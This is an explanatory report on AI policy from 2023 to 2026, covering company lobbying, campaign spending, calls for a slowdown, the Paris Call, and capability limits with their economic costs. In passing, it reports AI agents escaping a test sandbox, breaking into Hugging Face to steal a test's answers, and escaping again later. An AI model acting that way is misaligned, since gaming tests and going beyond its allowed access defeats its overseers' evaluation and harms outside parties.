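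But a government might refuse a ban that would cost little because it expects a costlier one to follow. Lists of prohibitions tend to grow. The EU's list went from four proposed bans to ten in five years, and the campaign added two examples to its own in less than a year. The organizers also suggest national regulators that license advanced AI, mandatory audits, severe penalties and an international body modeled on the nuclear inspectorate. Once inspectors had access to a company's models to look for self-copying, governments could ask them to check for much else.

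The standard of proof could make even a single ban expensive. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, by a group of scientists from China and Western countries, puts the burden on developers to show that their systems won't cross a red line, for example through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. According to the article on the OECD site, developers of today's language models probably can't do this, and if they can't, they must rethink how they build AI. The article compares this to nuclear power, where an operator must prove that a plant is extremely safe before starting it.

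That may well be the right standard for a technology that could cause a catastrophe. But an official who read the article could reasonably conclude that even the campaign's examples that would cost businesses least would take most current AI products off the market. The campaign's supporters can reply that negotiators could choose a lower standard, such as passing agreed tests. Negotiators made a similar concession when they let chemical companies cover sensitive equipment during inspections.

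There is little direct evidence that the United States refused because it feared that narrow bans would widen. The AI Action Plan's complaint about "burdensome regulations" and Trump's promise not to rein AI in are consistent with that fear. But American officials objected mainly to who would make the rules, and they did not publicly offer to accept narrow bans if others guaranteed that the list would stay short. Such guarantees are possible. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers never became a limit on lasers in general, and members of the Rotterdam Convention have used its consensus rule to keep white asbestos off its list for two decades.

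A short, fixed list of red lines would still need the robust enforcement that the Call asked for, and most of the cost would come from enforcement. Amodei paired even his narrow ban with systems for evaluating and verifying frontier AI. Governments could test which of the two explanations is right by proposing only his ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, without inspections. If the United States refused that too, the value of its AI industry would almost certainly not be the reason.

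## What AI companies ask for and what they oppose

Amodei's proposal to the Security Council was one of many requests for rules that AI companies have made since 2023. Over the same years, several of these companies lobbied against rules that legislators had already drafted. There are three common explanations:

1. Companies call for distant global rules in order to delay rules that would affect them sooner.
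2. Executives mean what they say, but a company that slowed down alone would lose to its rivals, so they will accept only a rule that binds everyone.
3. Large companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. This is regulatory capture, and David Sacks accuses the frontier developers of it.

A company that builds dangerous AI only because its competitors do would benefit from a treaty and might help write it, but one that was just trying to delay regulation would start lobbying against the treaty as soon as governments had a draft.

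### OpenAI from 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability. Days later, he and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for AI, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict the release of systems. These rules would not apply to projects below a high threshold. They also suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grow each year.

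That same week, Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said it had no plans to leave. In June, Time magazine published a paper OpenAI had sent to EU officials the previous September. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, one of its language models, was not a high-risk system by itself, because the risk depended on how people used it. These positions are compatible, since the inspectors would have supervised future systems and the AI Act covered products already on sale. But the rule OpenAI wanted would have cost it almost nothing in 2023, unlike the rule it resisted.

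By 2025 Altman had turned against licensing. In March OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. On May 8 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing their models would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He also said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of state rules, and asked for a single, light federal framework. Politics may explain part of the change, since companies tend to ask for policies they can get, and licensing had some support in Washington in 2023 but hardly any under Trump.

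### Fights over state laws

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed safety plans, outside audits and a way to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophes. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, opposed the bill. In an August 2024 letter to State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, OpenAI's Jason Kwon argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could drive engineers out of California.

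Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, including one that would stop the state from penalizing developers before any harm had occurred. After State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, made many of them, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though he said he wasn't certain. Elon Musk supported the bill, which would have applied to his own company, xAI. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

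Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mostly required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had joined the EU's code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it in September. Meta called the law a positive step, but only after it had passed.

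Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark complained in June 2025 that an early version of New York's RAISE Act was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after bringing it closer to California's law, and OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version.

Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to protect AI developers from lawsuits over disasters, even ones that killed 100 people, if the developers had published safety reports and had not acted recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. In July, Illinois enacted a frontier AI law that is stricter than California's because it requires annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

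Companies also disagreed about whether states should make such laws at all. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were pressing for the ban. Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal.

| Company | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | Overriding state laws, 2025 | Slowdown call, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
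|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support after changes | Endorsed it | Opposed the ten-year ban | Made the call | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted federal or EU compliance to count instead | Asked for it | Altman agreed | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | No endorsement | Asked for it | Demis Hassabis agreed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Opposed | Praised it after passage | Lobbied for it | Not among the leaders who answered that day | Did not sign |

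### Campaign money

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections. It started in August 2025 with a $100 million budget to support politicians friendly to AI and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back, according to Fortune (2025). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reports that they then gave another $25 million, while Silicon Valley was spending heavily to fend off state rules. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, and his wife also gave $12.5 million each, according to the news site NOTUS.

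The network said it raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat. Its election filings that January showed only about $50 million. The rest may be pledges, and gifts to affiliates that don't have to name their donors.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates AI safety and has ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). A spokesman said the group may use Anthropic's gift only to educate the public about AI policy. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to one of those super PACs. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million in all by the end of June 2026, but it doesn't disclose its donors.

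Meta built its own political committees. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, lists one with $45 million and another with $20 million for California, though it describes both as dormant. Ordinary lobbying is much cheaper. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta spent more than $24 million, but its lobbying covered many subjects besides AI.

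The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in New York City. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, puts their combined spending in the primaries at $50.7 million, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores, who lost in June. Six months after OpenAI had welcomed the RAISE Act, a network that its president had helped to fund was campaigning against the act's author. Brockman gave his own money, and a company doesn't control its executives' donations, but a legislator considering a similar law would still notice the campaign against Bores.

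The spending may also have backfired. Bores said it "really served to elevate the issue of AI." By late October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election while holding $34 million in cash. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Most of the Republicans they backed lost in November, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it was a rival in that campaign, and the candidates may have lost for other reasons.

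### Calls for a slowdown

In June 2026 Anthropic said developers needed a way to pause together. According to Quartz (2026), it argued that one company pausing alone would only change who leads the field. It said a credible slowdown would need several leading developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. That month Altman asked G7 leaders for an international forum to set standards for testing AI, according to SecurityWeek.

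In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." More than 1,200 had signed by the next day. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

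The signatories of the frontier lab employee open letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, according to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) notes critics' reply that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could in theory stop on its own.

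Amodei went further on September 12, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier developer, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to hosting the evaluators, and Amodei wanted governments to require the same of its competitors.

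Three of those competitors responded within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right." Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He also said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work. This could be an expensive sign of sincerity, though companies delay going public for many reasons.

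Nvidia, which supplies most of their chips, disagreed. Days later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against slowing down and advised developers to "run as fast as you can," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). A slowdown might let a leading developer keep its customers and its rank, but Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips.

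Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture." President Trump rejected the slowdown soon afterward.

### The antitrust suit

Voluntary coordination carried a legal risk. On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to compete less, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent paying customers across the country.

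The suit's evidence of an agreement was largely the exchange of public statements on September 12. That may not prove an agreement, because competitors can express the same opinion without making a deal. But the suit's economic logic is sound. If companies agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get less for their money, at least until the slowdown prevents some harm to them.

Amodei had expected the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for conversations about safety. Altman thought companies need not wait for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. The plaintiffs did not object to the companies lobbying for regulation or an exemption.

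Some of the legislators who had fought the industry urged AI developers to work together. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind the three strongest state laws on frontier AI wrote that coordinated efforts to pace AI were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their letter and the lawsuit help explain why companies want the government involved, since it can order a slowdown without breaking antitrust law.

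### The Paris Call

The declaration that President Macron hosted on November 9 was less risky for companies. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists that day's signatories. The next day's list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Stanciuc reports that the United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. China, Google and Meta didn't sign either.

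Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to keep the means of shutting down models within their control, including during training. They also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. That wording lets a company argue that it already does enough. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

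The declaration's strongest sentence commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. Companies must already comply with any binding standards a country has, and if it has none, the promise adds nothing until the country writes some. The declaration has no penalties and no body to judge whether a company has kept its word.

Despite its absence, Google does make some promises of this kind. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in December Google joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia in signing the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI that followed a meeting with King Charles III. Nvidia signed less than three months after its chief executive told the industry to run, which suggests that the principles don't require anyone to slow down.

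### Cover for delay

OpenAI's conduct up to 2025 is the best evidence that companies use global proposals to delay nearer ones. OpenAI wanted the EU's draft law to focus on uses of AI. It responded to California's draft by saying that Congress should act, but when Congress asked for Altman's views, he wanted a light framework. Each argument was reasonable on its own, and many people without a financial interest agreed that one national law would be better than 50 state laws. But a company that sincerely preferred a strict national law would have put as much effort into getting one as into stopping the states.

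Anthropic fits this explanation less well, because it endorsed SB 53 while the bill could still fail and paid for a campaign in favor of AI safety rules. But its support often required little sacrifice. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish plans that Anthropic already published. SB 1047 would have required more of Anthropic, which gave the bill cautious support only after getting changes that weakened it.

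Companies can also change their minds for good reasons. Amodei wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally." Statements from before July 2026 may therefore not reflect what executives believe now.

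### Trapped by competition

The July letter describes a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. This explains why a company would ask for a slowdown while still training stronger models.

Competition doesn't explain the earlier opposition to testing and safety plans. It is a much better excuse for refusing to stop alone than for opposing modest rules that also bind competitors. SB 1047 and the AI Act applied to every large developer that served California or the EU, so OpenAI's main rivals would have faced the same duties. Chinese developers that did business elsewhere could have escaped them, but writing a safety plan would hardly have made an American company lose its lead.

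Competition does not rule out every unilateral step either. OpenAI paused model training after the July break-in and again in September after another escape, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says its AI agents escaped a secure 'sandbox' again last weekend* (2026). A short pause after an embarrassing incident is a much smaller step than slowing down for a year, but it shows that a frontier developer has some room to act alone.

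Amodei wrote that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead, which limits how much a slowdown among democracies could achieve. Companies that hold this view would support a long slowdown only if China joined. Until governments are close to such a deal, companies give up very little by asking for one.

### Regulatory capture

In October 2025, Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of causing state rules that damaged start-ups. Companies in many industries have used regulation this way. Mistral's chief executive made a similar point about large companies and the AI Act.

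The details of the state laws count against the charge. The main duties under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares nearly every start-up. OpenAI's 2023 proposal also exempted smaller projects, and Clark complained that the first version of the RAISE Act might hurt small companies. A company that wanted to burden start-ups would have objected to the exemptions. Andreessen Horowitz speaks for start-ups, but it has also invested in large AI companies, including OpenAI.

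The charge is more plausible for rules about controlling a model after its release, which would burden Anthropic and OpenAI much less than competitors that publish their models for download. In the Paris Call, developers acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards. Mistral and Hugging Face signed anyway, perhaps because the text also praises downloadable models.

A slowdown could also keep companies in their current ranking. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." He probably meant to reassure them, but a leading company has more reason to want this than one trying to catch up.

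Sacks's dare can't distinguish a company hoping for regulatory capture from one that sincerely fears losing to its rivals, because both would keep racing until the government imposed rules. If the companies had responded by slowing down together, they would have strengthened the case of the customers who sued them six days later.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Companies' reactions to a detailed bill would be more informative than further declarations. The most useful test would be a bill that is costly for every frontier developer and exempts small developers.

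| Test | If companies want delay | If competition traps them | If they want capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A costly bill covers every frontier developer | They ask for a later date or a different legislature | They support it before it passes | They support it if it hurts challengers more |
| The bill exempts small developers | They oppose the bill anyway | They accept the exemption | They try to narrow the exemption |
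| Regulators offer to check that rivals comply | They find new objections | They drop most of their objections | They ask for checks that rivals can't afford |

Motives can overlap, and people in the same company can have different ones. Pachocki signed the employees' letter while Brockman was funding candidates who opposed regulation, and both may have been sincere. OpenAI's record before 2026 looks most like an attempt to delay regulation. Anthropic's looks most like that of a company trapped by competition, though it has rarely had to support anything expensive. The charge that either company wants to crush start-ups has the least evidence behind it.

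The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit will provide another test, much as trial inspections did for chemical companies. If AI companies give evaluators real access and publish even embarrassing findings, their requests for a treaty will deserve more trust. If the antitrust suit gets far enough, the plaintiffs' lawyers can also demand internal messages, which may show what executives told one another about the slowdown before they endorsed it in public.

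## Proposed limits on AI capability and what they would cost

AI companies would lose almost nothing under a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, but a limit on how powerful AI may become would restrict what they compete on. Three recent proposals come close to such a limit. A research institute drafted a full treaty, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a law with waiting periods, and OpenAI's leaders suggested ceilings that developers would raise over time. No government has adopted any of them.

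### A treaty that caps training compute

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose the strictest limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to build superintelligence. Their draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so they set the limits low:

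| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only listed methods |
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Further training of a finished model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Running more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) in one cluster | Only in monitored facilities |
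| Research toward more capable general AI | Restricted |
| Running existing models | Allowed |

The draft's cap on computing is a tenth of the amount at which the EU's heavier duties begin. Two well-known models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, used four to five times the draft's limit.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would take two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a company would struggle to train a forbidden model on one small hidden cluster. But they would perform 10^22 operations in about a week, so the rule on medium-sized training runs would be much easier to break.

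The draft agreement would not restrict businesses that use today's AI, and it makes exceptions for specialized systems such as self-driving cars. Frontier developers could keep selling their existing models but would have to stop building better ones, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up the American lead in AI and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. They also say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, so they suggest starting with transparency measures.

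### Amodei's waiting periods

Dario Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he instead proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and rules to pace the frontier. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. The government or licensed testers could block a model's release and even its training. Developers could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds until their safety measures caught up. The plan gives no figure for these thresholds, so nobody can yet say which models it would stop.

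The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one. After training a much stronger model, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve the next. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) links this gap to pressure from investors. During those 14 days, Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest, and paused the general release of new frontier models.

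Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six of the length Amodei recommends for the law would total 12 to 18 months.

A waiting period would leave most of what customers buy unaffected, because the speed limit by itself would let a company sell a new model immediately. The waiting period would also delay the next model by less than its own length, since researchers could keep using older AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At that rate, even a developer that gave up all AI help for 90 days would fall only about 45 days behind.

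### OpenAI's movable ceiling

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but only after developers showed they had adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Its cost to business is therefore impossible to estimate. OpenAI says its September pause in training its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost," but gives no amount.

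OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss is better. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options.

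Unlike training compute, this measure reflects improvements in pretraining efficiency, because a more efficient method lowers the loss even when the amount of computing stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers the measure to compute alone for this reason.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Anthropic used. A limit on loss alone would have treated the two models the same. It would also encourage developers to do more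 reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path."

Kaplan also points out that each company tests models on its own code, so a score of 0.80 at OpenAI does not mean the same as 0.80 at Anthropic. A shared test would solve this only if nobody trained on it, and checking that would require access to each company's training data. OpenAI's proposal names no outside checker, but Kaplan's reply raises the idea of evaluators inside the companies.

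Negotiators would also have little time to choose a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. If governments set the limit 0.05 below the current loss, developers would reach it in less than four months at the new rate, compared with more than two years at the old one.

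### What a delay would cost

As a rough estimate, if AI adds *g* percentage points to GDP each year, a limit that delays all of AI's gains by *d* years would leave GDP each year about *g* × *d* percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

Goldman Sachs's forecast of 7% over ten years works out at 0.7 points a year. Applied to the American economy of about $32 trillion, it gives:

- One 90-day delay: 0.7 × (90 ÷ 365) = 0.17% of GDP, or about $55 billion a year
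- A three-year halt: 0.7 × 3 = 2.1% of GDP, or about $670 billion a year

The loss ends if AI's gains eventually level off, because the delayed economy then catches up. If the gains level off at 7%, the 90-day delay costs a total of 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over about a decade, and the three-year halt costs 21%.

The table repeats the calculation for a low and a high forecast, since published estimates range from about 1% to 45% over ten years.

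| Delay | AI adds 1% in ten years | AI adds 7% | AI adds 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.004% of GDP a year | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 90 days | 0.02% | 0.17% | 1.1% |
| Four delays of 90 days | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Three years | 0.3% | 2.1% | 13.5% |

Repeated waits work more like a speed limit than a pause. Suppose a developer produces a much stronger model every six months, and each wait delays the next model by a full three months. The interval grows to nine months, so progress slows to two-thirds of its former speed. After ten years, AI would have added about 4.7% to GDP instead of 7%.

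The same wait would slow progress more as AI research accelerates. If AI could build its successor in one month, a three-month wait would cut the pace by three-quarters. The rule would cost little while progress was slow and a great deal once AI was rapidly improving itself, which is when Amodei most wants the rule to slow progress.

These sums probably overstate the cost in one respect, because businesses would go on gaining from existing models during a delay.

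The calculations also leave out the effect on investment. A 90-day wait would give companies little reason to cancel data centers, but a three-year halt would give them good reason to. Investors did not seem alarmed by the milder measures. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the postponed training, though they had fallen below their initial price the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a binding law.

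The formula also leaves out any jump in growth from much stronger AI. Limits that kept AI as an assistant would cost the difference between what assistive and autonomous systems add to the economy. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Sytsma's 2025 estimate concerning this gap for the short-term benefits that restrictions might forgo. The gap would widen every year. If assistive AI added 0.7 points to annual growth and autonomous AI would have added 3 points, the economy would be about a fifth smaller after ten years with only assistive AI.

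### Growth against the risk of extinction

Whether 2% of GDP is a high cost depends on the harm the limit prevents. The economist Charles Jones compared cost and harm in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), using a model in which AI makes people richer but might kill everyone.

Jones's rule depends on three numbers: the growth that AI brings each year (*g*), the yearly risk of extinction (*δ*), and the value of a year of life compared with a year's consumption (*v*). Under the rule, society should continue with AI as long as *g* ÷ *δ* is greater than *v*. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for Americans today. In the main example, AI brings 10% growth a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The ratio is 10, which is above 6, so people should accept the risk at first.

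They should eventually stop accepting it, because as people get richer they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, which is a common assumption, *v* reaches 10 after 40 years, and they should stop then. Survivors would be 55 times richer, but the total risk of extinction would have been one in three. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, they should stop after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4%. People who agree on every fact about AI could therefore still disagree about how long to continue, because they value extra consumption differently.

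Jones also finds that people should accept a much higher risk of extinction if AI helps them live longer. Medical progress and extinction both affect survival, so longer lives can offset the risk in a way that extra consumption can't.

The forecasts that governments cite are far below 10% a year. With Jones's value of 6, a permanent 7% gain in consumption would justify a total extinction risk of only about 1.1%. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the risk at around 10%. To justify a 10% risk, AI would have to nearly double consumption under the first assumption and triple it under the second.

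The same method applies to a delay. Even if a three-year halt made people 2.1% poorer forever, it would be worth the cost if it lowered the probability of extinction by about 0.35 percentage points. It is hard to know whether it would. A halt might lower the risk by much more if it gave researchers time to solve safety problems, but it might raise the risk if it moved AI development to less careful countries.

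In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how quickly each sector of the economy should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. They find that adoption should be slow at first and then speed up if society can learn about the dangers over time and may be unable to undo the damage. They also find that if the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly. In that case, the economic value of AI would be a reason for caution. But their model is about using the technology, so it supports restrictions in particular sectors more directly than a cap on training.

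### Stopping frontier training while AI stays in use

The low cost estimates assume that today's AI stays in service while developers stop building stronger models. Governments could probably enforce this. Scher and colleagues point out that frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, made by a concentrated supply chain. Inspectors could find the largest sites, partly by their power consumption, and check whether the chips there were training new models or running old ones. Companies that only buy AI services would not be inspected.

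Training and ordinary use are harder to separate in developers' finances. Each frontier model is a developer's next product, and developers hope its sales will help pay for the one after it. Under a limit on training, customers could keep the AI they already use, but investors who had paid for future models would lose much of the return they expected. The industry could therefore fight a limit even if it cost the rest of the economy little. Vaynman and Volpe's concern about integration also applies, because inspectors who could tell training from ordinary use might learn a great deal about both.

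Finished models also need more training as customers find faults and criminals find ways around the safeguards. The draft treaty would allow up to 10^23 operations of this training, but a developer could use it to make the model more capable. Inspectors would therefore have to check the training methods as well as the amount of computing.

Better algorithms weaken a compute cap over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year. At that rate:

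- After about four years, a model trained at the 10^24 cap could match one that needed 10^26 operations when the treaty began.
- To keep the same capabilities under watch, governments would have to lower the 16-chip threshold to a single chip in about two and a half years.

A breakthrough could do this much faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave developers about two years' worth of such progress at once.

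A cap on training compute could fail badly if it were set too high. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train, often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of those models advanced the frontier. A ban at 10^26 operations, the threshold for dangerous models in California's failed SB 1047, would therefore have allowed most of Anthropic's progress. McCandlish added that people often overestimate the computing behind these models, which suggests that outsiders can't reliably enforce a cap by guessing how much computing a model used.

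This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research too. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary expertise, and that governments could monitor them through interviews and whistleblower programs. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Such restrictions would also extend the treaty from controlling a few large buildings to controlling what scientists may work on, with a much greater risk of abuse.

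The plan calls for the cap to take effect before anyone trains a model that can do much of the work of AI research. Otherwise, existing models could help find better algorithms that undermine the cap, and governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. METR's finding that AI was nearly doubling Anthropic's rate of progress suggests that developers are close to this point, if they have not already passed it. A treaty signed in 2025 would have left existing models alone, but one signed now might have to restrict some of their uses.

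### What China would get

Any of these limits would be hard to sustain without China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their draft therefore gives the two countries equal power from the start. They would be the first members of the governing council, and each could veto decisions.

The draft also uses trade to encourage countries to join. Members could own and operate advanced AI chips under supervision, while countries that stayed out would lose access to them and might face sanctions. The Montreal Protocol put similar pressure on countries that had not joined. The threat would be weaker against China than against most countries, because China makes some of its own chips. But the offer could still be attractive to China, because the United States already restricts Chinese access to the best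 chips and could relax those restrictions in return for inspections.

Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety without making that trade. His plan keeps American export controls, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he supports three bills to strengthen them. The controls protect the American lead, which Amodei thinks gives American companies room to slow down. They also leave China with less to gain from joining, since a limit would keep it in second place and it still couldn't buy the chips.

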